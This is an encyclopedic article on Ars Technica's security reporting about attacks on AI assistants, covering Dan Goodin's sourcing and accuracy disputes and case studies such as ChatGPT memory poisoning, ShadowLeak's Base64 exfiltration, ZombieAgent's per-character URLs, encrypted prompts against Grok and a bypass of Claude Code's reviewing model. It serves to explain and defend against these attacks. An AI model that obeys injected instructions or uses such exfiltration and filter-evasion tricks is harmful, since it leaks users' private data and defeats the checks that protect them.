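# Dan Goodin and Ars Technica's security reporting on AI attacks

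## The security desk, its sources and its tone

Ars Technica is an American website that covers technology and science. Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded it in 1998, and the magazine publisher Condé Nast bought it in 2008. Dan Goodin is its security editor. His AI reporting covers two subjects: attacks that turn AI assistants against their users, and claims that hackers are using AI to break into other systems. This account is based on researchers' write-ups and on pages that quote or discuss Goodin's articles, not on the articles themselves.

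Goodin joined the site in 2012 after working for The Register, the Associated Press and Bloomberg News, according to a byline that the software company Keeper Security (2017) quoted when it sued him. At the time he covered malware, computer espionage and hardware hacking. He has a master's degree in journalism from the University of California, Berkeley, according to the blog Plugin Vulnerabilities, one of his harshest critics. The radio segments collected in Science Friday's *Dan Goodin* are about a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption and about hackers who hijack computers to mine bitcoin. He came to AI from conventional computer security, where a flaw is something the vendor should have found and now has to fix.

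Two of Goodin's colleagues covered related subjects. Sean Gallagher was the site's information security and national security editor for ten years before he moved to a security company, as Sophos' *Sean Gallagher* records. Benj Edwards was its senior AI reporter until March 2026. Since 2024, Condé Nast has had a content agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which is one of the products whose flaws Goodin covers.

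### Prompt injection

ChatGPT and similar assistants run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text in response to text. Developers can connect an LLM to tools such as email, a browser or a command line, and an LLM that uses them to act for a user is called an AI agent. Most of the attacks in Goodin's AI stories exploit a weakness in how agents process text.

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarize the day's email. One message looks like a garden center newsletter, but the sender has added a paragraph in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to look up her latest bank balance, add it to the end of a picture's web address, and display the picture. The application joins the developer's rules, the woman's request and the text of every email into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which an LLM handles text, and the model continues that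 sequence. Developers can label the emails and train the model to give labeled text less weight, which makes it less likely to follow the hidden paragraph but doesn't guarantee that it won't. If it does, the application requests the picture from the attacker's server and sends the bank balance as part of the address.

Security researchers call the last step, sending private data to an attacker, data exfiltration. The attack as a whole is zero-click because the victim doesn't have to click or approve anything.

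The software developer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in 2022 for attacks that get an LLM application to follow an attacker's instructions. When the instructions are in content that the model reads for its user, as in the newsletter, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. The name alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks arise from mixing trusted and untrusted text. Database programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but an LLM receives everything in one stream.

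Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker controls, and a way to send information out. The woman's assistant has all three. Willison listed 14 products in which he had seen the problem between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. Vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send data out. This stops the particular theft, but the model is still just as likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

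Many companies also sell guardrails, meaning rules or filters that block unwanted behavior. Willison is deeply suspicious of products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He distrusts them because an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endlessly many ways. A filter that stops 95 out of 100 attempts gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

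Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model by writing a prompt that gets it to break its own safety rules, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. The user is the victim of an indirect prompt injection, and may have asked only for a summary. The distinction matters to a story's readers because someone who would never try to jailbreak a chatbot can still lose data to a prompt injection.

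### Where the stories come from

Most security stories start when a researcher or security firm finds a flaw and builds a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack works. By convention, the finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The desk explains the finding to readers who would not get through the technical write-up, and adds the vendor's response and comment from outside experts. A proof of concept does not show whether anyone has used the attack in the wild, meaning against real targets for criminal or political ends.

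A 2019 case shows unusually closely how the desk deals with a source, because the source was annoyed enough to publish the correspondence. Plugin Vulnerabilities, which sells warnings about flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress, had been publishing flaws before fixes existed, in protest at the moderators of WordPress's support forum. Attackers then used several of them. Plugin Vulnerabilities' *Ars Technica and Dan Goodin's Idea of Good Faith* (2019) reprints an email in which Goodin set out the dates for three add-ons and asked the company to correct any errors. In one case, the attack came 11 days after the flaw was published. Goodin also asked whether the company warned developers first, how much money it made, and whether it felt bad for the people harmed, and he requested concise answers that were not "too argumentative". The questions were pointed, but the email gave the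 subject of a critical story a chance to correct the facts before publication.

Sources differ in what they stand to gain. An independent researcher such as Johann Rehberger, who showed in 2024 how to plant false memories in ChatGPT, earns a reputation and perhaps a bug bounty, a payment from a vendor for reporting a flaw. He has no product to sell, though a dramatic demonstration will bring him more attention. Academics need publishable papers, which gives them a reason to develop new methods and measure success rates, sometimes under laboratory conditions that differ from the product people use.

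Radware, which developed the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's research agent, sells security products, so publicizing a frightening discovery also advertises its business. Others can still check a working demonstration, and a vendor that fixes a flaw has in effect confirmed it. The commercial interest is a stronger reason for caution about broader claims, such as how many companies are in danger and what they should buy.

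Some sources fit none of these descriptions. Tavis Ormandy, who found the flaw behind the Keeper lawsuit, worked for Google, and Keeper's product came with an operating system made by a Google rival. AI companies publish accounts of criminals misusing the companies' models, and outside researchers disputed one such report from Anthropic in 2025.

### Tone

The headlines of 12 Goodin articles, quoted on other pages, suggest his tone. Seven are from early 2025 and appear in a list of recent work on the journalist profile *Dan Goodin*. Most of the seven are plain statements, such as that an iPhone app from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek sends data unencrypted, or that Oracle has "reportedly" suffered two breaches. One introduces an explanation, "What is device code phishing, and why are Russian spies so successful at it?" Another is a dry joke about an attack on Google's assistant: "Gemini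 hackers can deliver more potent attacks with a helping hand from… Gemini". Only one is openly alarmed, saying that the threat from certain flaws in VMware's software "is hard to overstate".

The other five are much louder. Old Linux servers are "the blighted slum houses of the Internet". Some of the verbs assign blame before the reader knows what happened. A researcher "with a grudge" is "dropping Web 0days on innocent users" (a zero-day is, roughly, a flaw with no fix yet), and Microsoft is "forcing" people to install a flawed program.

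Goodin also sounds impatient with vendors in the passages of the Keeper article that the company's complaint quotes. He reasoned that if an outsider could find such a bug so quickly, people inside the software company should have found it first.

Twelve headlines are a small, skewed sample. The five sensational ones appear on these pages because they angered someone enough to complain, and only two of the twelve concern AI products. They suggest that Goodin explains things clearly, favors loaded verbs in some headlines, and rarely gives a careless company the benefit of the doubt.

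### Disputes over accuracy

The most serious dispute reached a federal court in Illinois. On December 15, 2017, Goodin reported Ormandy's discovery that a malicious website could steal passwords from Keeper, a password manager that came with some copies of Windows 10. Keeper Security sued Goodin and Condé Nast four days later. It alleged defamation, commercial disparagement and a deceptive trade practice, and sought damages and the article's removal.

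Keeper Security did not deny the bug but objected mainly that it lay in a browser extension, which users had to install separately. A theft also required the user to sign in to the extension, store passwords in Keeper and visit a website built for the attack. The company knew of no customer who had lost data.

Ars Technica revised the article twice within those four days, and the headlines trace a retreat:

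| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| First | "Microsoft is forcing users to install a critically flawed password manager" |
| Second | "Microsoft forced users to install a password manager with a critical flaw" |
| Third | "For 8 days Windows bundled a password manager with a critical plugin flaw" |

Goodin also revised the text. He had first written that an outsider found "a 16-month-old vulnerability", then changed this to a bug similar to the older one. Keeper was right to complain about these points. A reader of the first headline could easily have concluded that owning a new Windows computer was enough to put passwords at risk.

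The defendants responded to the defamation claim in February 2018 by saying that the report was true in substance, and that Goodin had made some of the changes Keeper wanted and declined others. They also asked the court to strike the case under California's law against SLAPPs, lawsuits meant to silence public criticism. Techdirt's *Keeper Security Reminds Everyone Why You Shouldn't Use It* (2018) sided entirely with Goodin, but it made a sound legal point. A company that counts as a public figure has to show that a journalist knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, and a reporter who corrects an article on request does not appear to have done either.

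Security specialists mostly sided with Goodin too. In the reactions gathered in Techdirt's *Keeper Security Files Bullshit SLAPP Suit Against Ars Technica* (2017), Nicholas Weaver asked who would use a password manager without its browser extension, which somewhat weakens Keeper's main objection. Robert Graham recalled an interview in which Goodin correctly told him he was wrong. The case ended on March 30, 2018, when both the lawsuit and Ars Technica's countermove under the SLAPP law were dismissed, and the site added further clarifications to the article. This outcome looks more like an agreement than a court's verdict on the reporting.

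In December 2024 Plugin Vulnerabilities made a broader accusation, writing that Goodin has "a long track record of making things up". The blog has an obvious grievance, since it was the "researcher with a grudge" of the 2019 headline, but its complaints are specific enough to examine.

One of the clearest examples involves Orange, Spain's second-largest mobile carrier. In January 2024 an intruder got into the account Orange used to manage its internet addresses, and much of its network went down for about three hours. Goodin's headline was that a "ridiculously weak" password had caused the disaster. Plugin Vulnerabilities' *Password Strength Doesn't Matter if a Hacker Knows The Password* (2024) objected that malware had stolen the password, so a stronger one would not have helped.

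The facts support the blog. Orange confirmed that the intruder had used "infostealer" malware, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Weak password blamed for three hour Orange outage in Spain*. TechRadar's *Orange Spain taken offline following massive cyberattack caused by "ridiculously weak" password* reports that the malware took the password, "ripeadmin", from an administrator's computer in September 2023. Goodin's headline gave the wrong cause, but by the blog's account he reported the malware in his fourth paragraph, so he didn't conceal or invent anything. The other two outlets also put the weak password in their headlines, and TechRadar drew partly on Ars Technica, which suggests how a misleading emphasis can spread.

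The blog's other complaints vary in quality. In 2019 it objected to the term "zero-day", which it reserves for flaws that attackers exploit before the developer knows of them. The WordPress trade press also used the term more loosely, as in WP Tavern's *PluginVulnerabilities.com is Protesting WordPress.org Support Forum Moderators by Publishing Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. A stronger complaint is that the first version of Goodin's article linked the blog to a similarly named business that had closed years earlier.

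The charge of fabrication rests on a 2024 article in which, the blog says, Goodin made up an "override mechanism" in WordPress's official directory of add-ons. There was a real loophole. Plugin Vulnerabilities' *WPScan Ignores That Security Issue From Website of Their Boss, Matt Mullenweg* (2024) quoted a security company's finding that anyone could still download add-ons after the directory had closed them. Whether Goodin invented something or described that loophole clumsily depends on his exact wording. The complaints that can be checked show overstated headlines and some careless details, which are real faults in a security reporter but less serious than fabrication.

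In February 2026, Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up. The article came from the site's AI section, not its security desk. Ars Technica later fired Edwards for his part in it.

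## 2024 to January 2026: attacks on assistants and repairs that failed

### False memories in ChatGPT

In February 2024, OpenAI began testing a long-term memory for ChatGPT. The assistant saves details about a user, such as a name or a job, and the application adds them to the model's input in later conversations. Johann Rehberger found that strangers could also write to this memory.

Rehberger's first blog post about the attack, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, covers instructions hidden in a Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. Instructions in a document worked easily, and ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a memory. Web pages were harder because the model tended not to use its memory tool after reading one. Rehberger suspected at first that OpenAI had written a firm rule into the software, but he got past the tendency a few times by asking for a picture and a new memory together.

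In June 2024 Rehberger reported a memory attack that sent a user's conversations to the attacker, whereas the previous one could only mislead the user with false memories. The planted memory contained instructions for ChatGPT to display an invisible picture with its replies and to put the conversation in the picture's web address. The attacker's server then received everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered. Starting a new chat didn't help, because the memory carried over. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI had introduced a check on such addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version. The macOS app, released the following year, was still vulnerable.

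OpenAI had closed Rehberger's May report on false memories as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed, because an outsider could tamper with a user's stored data. The company's bounty rules probably explain the decision. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* reported in 2023 that the rules excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses, because these are not discrete bugs with a direct fix. The rules made an exception for problems with a verifiable effect on security, and the June demonstration seems to have qualified. In March 2026, OpenAI started a bounty program that accepts prompt injections against its agents if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026).

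The September 2024 repair to the macOS app blocked the leak through pictures, but a web page or document could still plant a memory. Rehberger advised users to check their stored memories regularly. The security company Tenable later planted memories through the comment sections of blogs and news sites, even though OpenAI had by then moved web browsing to a separate model with no access to memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists the flaw as unpatched.

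Goodin wrote Ars Technica's story on Rehberger's attack, according to Anvilogic's *Memory Manipulation Vulnerability in ChatGPT Raises Concerns for Data Exfiltration* (2024). Al-Sibai's *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds* accurately reported two main points from it, that OpenAI had closed the first report and that its patch stopped data from leaving but did not fix the memory flaw. The mechanism may have been less clear to readers. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) reproduced a passage in which the victim opens a link to a "malicious image", but in Rehberger's demonstration the instructions were on a web page and the image was used to send data out. One reader of the blog asked whether this was a hack of ChatGPT at all, and another thought it altered a memory shared by every user.

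### Two attacks on Gemini

Google had anticipated the simplest version of the memory attack. Its assistant, Gemini, generally doesn't use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted content. In February 2025 Rehberger showed that an attacker could get around this restriction by delaying the tool use until after Gemini had processed the content.

His example was a document about Albert Einstein with hidden instructions at the top. When the user asked for a summary, Gemini wrote one and added an instruction to save certain facts about the user if the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no". It then offered to tell the user more about Einstein. When the user answered "yes", Gemini treated the planted instruction as the user's own request and saved that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

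Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. The likelihood rating was reasonable, since the victim had to upload a hostile document and then reply to the summary, only paying subscribers had the feature, and Gemini displayed a notice whenever it saved something. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* argues that the effect on one unlucky person could still be serious. The low rating looks harder to defend for the underlying technique, which Rehberger had reported to Google more than a year earlier. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach later used that technique to get around another Google safeguard, one that kept an injected instruction from immediately activating an unrelated agent (SafeBreach, 2026).

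Ars Technica's story described the attack as part of a longer history. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory* relays the story and focuses on temporary fixes. After an earlier attack by Rehberger, Google restricted the links Gemini could display. This blocked the known way to steal data, but Google did nothing further about delayed instructions.

The March 2025 story about Gemini giving hackers "a helping hand" covered *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), which automated the search for wording that makes an injection more effective. The search needs feedback on how close failed attempts came to working, and companies that keep their models private usually reveal too little to provide it. Google's fine-tuning service, which lets developers train Gemini further on their own examples, supplied that feedback.

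During fine-tuning, the service reports a "loss", a measure of how far the model is from producing the desired answer. The researchers submitted injections as training examples, with the attacker's preferred output as the desired answer. They set the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the model, to almost zero, so Gemini barely changed. They used the loss to judge how close each injection had come to working. The service shuffled the losses before returning them. To recover the order, the researchers submitted a series of increasingly garbled answers, whose losses should rise steadily.

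The researchers took 40 hand-written injections from a public benchmark and put 20 meaningless tokens before each one and 20 after. In each of 45 rounds, they used one fine-tuning job to estimate which of the 40 token positions was most worth changing, and another to try about a thousand tokens there. The search took about 15 hours per injection against Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning was free, so all the attacks together cost less than $10.

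| Version of the injection | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Success on Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original, hand-written | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| With tokens chosen at random | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| With tokens chosen by loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |

The middle row is a control in which the researchers replaced the losses with random numbers. It accounts for a little under half of the improvement, perhaps partly because the scoring credited each injection with its best result over all the rounds. In 15 of the 40 injections, the researchers also included a plain phrase telling the model to follow the new instruction. Using the real losses still added about 20 percentage points on both models. It added almost nothing when they tried the strings made for 1.0 Pro on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the random versions already succeeded 82.5% of the time. Attempts to send users to fake password pages succeeded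 in only about 10% to 20% of cases.

The researchers told Google about the attack in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate and required at least four examples per batch, so that a reported loss no longer corresponded to a single injection. These limits blocked this method of search but gave honest developers less control. They did not address hand-written injections, which had worked on more than a quarter of the tests without help from the service.

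### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services. Radware found that a single email could make the agent send private information from the user's inbox to an attacker.

The email looked like a note about a company restructuring. Its instructions, which the attacker could hide in white or tiny type, told the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to a supposed compliance website. Radware's *ShadowLeak* is unusually open about the failed attempts. The agent refused plain requests to send the data. It sometimes tried to open the attacker's web address when the email named the browsing tool to use, and did so more often when the email told it to keep trying. Even then, it often left out the personal details. The researchers finally told it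 to convert the details into Base64, a standard way of rewriting text as letters and digits, and described this as a security measure. Anyone who knows the format can decode Base64, but the software that made the web request now received only a harmless-looking string.

Radware reported a 100% success rate for this version. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email with the same wording and reports a 50% rate. The two companies may have tested different versions, since Radware had several and sent OpenAI an improved one a day after its first report. Either rate is high enough for an attacker who can send many emails.

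The victim's employer had little chance of noticing the attack, because Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers and contacted the attacker from there. The employer could see normal use of ChatGPT, but not the request that carried the data away. The user saw nothing either. In the picture attacks, the user's browser or app requests the picture, so the request leaves from a computer that the employer can monitor and may cross a network on which it can block suspicious sites. OpenAI also restricted the sources of pictures, whereas Radware found no limit on the addresses that the agent could open.

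Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI repaired it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on September 3. Radware published its findings on September 18. In its press release, Radware (2025) cited ChatGPT's 5 million paying business users as a sign of the possible scale. That figure overstates the exposure, because the attack could reach only people who had connected a source such as Gmail to Deep Research and asked it to go through the messages.

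### ZombieAgent

After OpenAI's repair, ChatGPT could open web addresses only as it had received them, without adding anything. Eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around the new rule.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around OpenAI's rule, which barred ChatGPT from writing data into a web address but still let it choose which address to open. The attacker's email supplied a list of complete addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT opened the ones that spelled out the private data, and the attacker's server recorded the visits. Rehberger had described the same idea in 2023.

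Radware also got around a newer protection for ChatGPT's memory. Once a chat had used a connected service such as Gmail, ChatGPT could no longer use its memory in that chat, which should have kept hostile emails from reaching the memory. But OpenAI had not blocked ChatGPT from consulting its memory first and Gmail afterward. A file that the user shared once could therefore plant a standing instruction to read and obey the attacker's latest email before answering any question. In another demonstration, the attack collected addresses from the victim's inbox and the attacker's server sent the same email to each of them, so the attack could spread through a company.

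OpenAI fixed these flaws on December 16, 2025, and Radware made them public on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. On January 28, OpenAI described a stricter rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), without mentioning ZombieAgent. Under this rule, ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a separate web crawler has already found it on the public web. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations, so the addresses it finds are unlikely to contain a user's secrets. With any other address, ChatGPT tries a different site or shows the user a warning.

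Addresses invented for one attack fail this check. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called the change a significant but incomplete improvement. The owner of a large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough to use one for each letter and digit. He suggested that ChatGPT should also refuse to visit the same address twice in a session, which would make it hard to spell anything with repeated letters.

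### Blocking techniques and limiting damage

Al-Sibai and Techzine took the same complaint from Ars Technica's coverage, that vendors block one technique but leave in place the weakness that the next one will use. This is correct as a description of the models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the usual remedies, including detecting attacks, training models to favor real instructions and marking which text is data. It concludes that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks it.

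Such remedies can look much more effective in tests than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two of them, marking trusted text and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, but more than 95% did when a program kept revising its attacks. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has conceded prompt injection may never go away entirely.

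The complaint is less convincing about damage. Stolen data has to leave through some tool that the developer has provided, and the developer can restrict that tool without recognizing any injection. Microsoft did this in May 2023, when it generally stopped its Bing chatbot from loading images after Rehberger reported the picture leak. OpenAI moved more slowly, but it broadened its rules from a check on pictures in one version of ChatGPT to a rule for every address that the assistant opens by itself. ZombieAgent got past a rule that was too narrow, so it is poor evidence that no rule can work.

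OpenAI argues for layered defenses by comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie convincingly, so a sensible employer trains the worker and also caps the refunds. In ChatGPT, training leads the model to refuse most attacks, and separate software checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes another defense, an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals find them.

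Experiments partly support this approach. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before it reached the user, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, which presumably made them easier to filter than the contents of a real inbox. An attacker might also hide data from a simple filter by encoding it, for example in Base64, which ShadowLeak used.

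In tests with five models, by contrast, *INFUSE* (2026) found that neither of two controls that restrict an agent's actions clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. Training a model to resist injections did help. The researchers had adapted the controls themselves for agents that work through a command line, so the result doesn't show that restricting actions fails in general. It does show that a restriction has to block the particular action the attacker wants, and a command line allows many different actions.

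Blocking the routes by which data leaves an account also doesn't protect a user whose assistant has stored something false. Radware altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory and got harmful advice from the chatbot, without any data leaving the account. Rehberger recommends requiring the user's approval before an assistant saves a memory, and before it uses any sensitive tool after reading untrusted text. This would have interrupted most of the attacks on memory, provided users read what they were approving. OpenAI worries that frequent warnings teach users to click without reading.

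Taking a tool away is more dependable, but it makes the assistant less useful. Willison points out that theft requires private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, so Deep Research could not have sent Gmail data to Radware's server if it had been able to read Gmail or browse the web but not both. It also could not have written reports that combine the two, which is why people connected it to Gmail. The NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack as far as possible, and considering not using an LLM where the remaining risk is intolerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

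## 2026: how the warnings about AI applications held up

Ars Technica's stories about hijacked AI assistants imply three predictions: the flaw will turn up at one vendor after another, nobody will find a general fix, and criminals will use it. Evidence from outside the site strongly supports the first. Evidence on the second is mixed, because the best defenses improved a great deal in 2026 without removing the flaw. On the third, criminals were certainly trying to exploit the flaw, but few of their attempts had demonstrably caused harm.

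### The same flaw at other companies

In August 2026 Ars Technica reported an attack on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The victim asks Grok to summarize an ordinary-looking web page, which contains a block of encrypted text, the means to decrypt it and a request to do so. Grok can run Python code, so it decrypts the block and finds instructions to build another "decryption key" from the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation, then open a web address that belongs to the attacker and includes this key. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), the user saw no warning and approved nothing.

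The encryption gets the instructions past guardrails that scan incoming text, because a scanner that doesn't run code can't decrypt them. In ShadowLeak, by contrast, the encoding hid the stolen data on its way out. Adversa also argues that Grok treated the decrypted instructions as more trustworthy because they arrived as the output of its own code. This is plausible, but Adversa gives no success rate for the same instructions in plain text and doesn't establish whether a weaker encoding would also have worked.

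The attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, according to Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026). The failures came from decryption errors, not a defense. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. The attacker also has to get the victim to show Grok the page, and SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) suggests this would take some persuasion.

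Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on June 3, wrote again twice in August, and could still reproduce the attack on August 19. xAI acknowledged the first report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa sells a product that it says stops such attacks on coding agents, and it withheld the working text of the attack. Outsiders therefore have less evidence for this flaw than they had for ShadowLeak, which OpenAI confirmed by fixing it.

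Adversa also used the trick in jailbreaking Google's Gemini, which then gave instructions for an incendiary weapon. By August this worked much less often. Adversa didn't know whether Google had changed its filters or its model.

Other AI products had similar problems. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions that a hidden input made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password in the same week as the Grok story. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click data theft from Rovo, an agent made by the workplace software company Atlassian. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July, all through the same flaw.

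Several cases closely resembled the older attacks on ChatGPT. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes how the email assistant Superhuman sent dozens of private emails to an attacker's Google Form through the web address of an image. Anthropic's Claude had a rule much like OpenAI's. It could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul used this exception to build a site that told Claude to find the user's profile by clicking through the alphabet. The clicks spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, much as ZombieAgent had spelled out data from Gmail. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

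These cases show that the problem was never limited to OpenAI and Google. They don't establish how often an attack on a typical assistant would succeed, because all of them are demonstrations by people who were looking for the flaw, and researchers rarely publish their failures.

### Coding agents and abandoned names

Another Ars Technica story from August 2026 was about coding agents, which write and run software for programmers. Many websites now publish plain-text guides, called llms.txt or llms-full.txt, to help AI systems read the site. Some of these guides name a code package, which is ready-made software that an agent can download from a public registry. If nobody has registered the name, anyone can claim it and upload whatever they like.

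Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms, and found 8,265 of these files. On 120 sites, about 2% of those scanned, a file pointed to a package or domain that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons, including renamed packages, copying errors and documentation that an AI had made up.

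The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server from any machine that ran them. Schneier (2026) quotes Ars Technica on the outcome in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. A machine at a Fortune 500 company responded within an hour, and a few dozen more followed, some at other Fortune 500 companies and some at startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

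Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguished this from prompt injection in a passage that a reader posted under Schneier's article, because nobody had planted a malicious instruction. The instruction can be honest and come from a company's own documentation, and it becomes dangerous later, when a stranger claims the abandoned name. A company can prevent this by correcting its file or registering the name itself, but it can't stop strangers from writing hostile emails. A human programmer who copied the command would have installed the same package.

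The study therefore supports a worry related to prompt injection, that agents act on outside text without checking where it leads, but it doesn't show that prompt injection itself has recurred. Schneier expects attackers to exploit this on the scale of the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. So far the only known packages are the researchers' own.

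### Whether anyone can repair it

The companies best placed to promise a fix for prompt injection have declined to do so. In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that the flaw may never go away and compared it to scams and social engineering (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI added that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user. At Google, Gavish (2026) likewise wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem you "solve" before moving on.

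AI vendors have something to gain from low expectations, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doesn't sell a chatbot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, described LLMs as "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C doubts that they can fix an LLM.

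The practical advice is to give a model reading a stranger's text no more access than the stranger would have. An assistant reading outside email would then have no access to sensitive tools. David C also warned that companies, which are now building LLMs into most applications, could face a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had pushed developers toward safer defaults.

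An experiment by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison discussed in June 2026, suggests one reason training hasn't removed the flaw. Developers put tags around each piece of text to mark whether it comes from the developer, the user or the model's own reasoning. The researchers found that models rely more on the style of the text than on its tags. A user's request for drug-making instructions could succeed if the user added a few lines that sounded like the model's private reasoning. When the researchers reworded such lines without changing their meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The example is a jailbreak, so these figures don't show how often a hidden instruction in an email would work. But the Gemini attack also relied on fake reasoning, which Gemini apparently treated as its own.

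Even so, simple injections now fail against some products far more often than the official pessimism might suggest. The most recent tests gave very different results:

| Test in 2026 | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 | 6,000 | 0% |
| Hidden instructions against Claude Code's auto mode | 720 | 0% |
| Encrypted instructions against Grok | About 20 | About 40% |
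| Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's auto mode | Not stated | 80% |

The emails came from a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from a test assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The assistant had explicit rules against revealing secrets or obeying commands in emails. About 2,000 people tried, and nobody got the secret. Willison was surprised, and took the result as a sign that the labs' training against injections was working. He still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a cleverer attempt might succeed even after 6,000 failures.

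Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a second model reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or seem to come from hostile text. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it in July with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is a strong result, but weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would provide, since the attempts reused the same 72 scenarios. Good scores on a fixed set of attacks can also mislead, as *The Attacker Moves Second* showed.

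Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands and missed about one in nine. This weakens the case for approval prompts, which Rehberger had recommended as a defense against attacks on memory.

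On August 27, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default on most Claude Code plans, Willison described how Rehberger had bypassed it. Rehberger got Claude to download and unpack an archive containing a file called struct.py, the name of a standard Python module. When Claude then ran some harmless-looking code, Python loaded the attacker's file instead of the standard one. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command it used.

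A user of the forum Lobsters objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, since Claude never obeyed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment" attack. The rates of 0% and 80% don't contradict each other, because Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions could take over Claude Code, while Rehberger found another way to run hostile code on the user's computer. The distinction doesn't make the attack any less harmful to the victim. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited network access and none of the user's passwords or keys.

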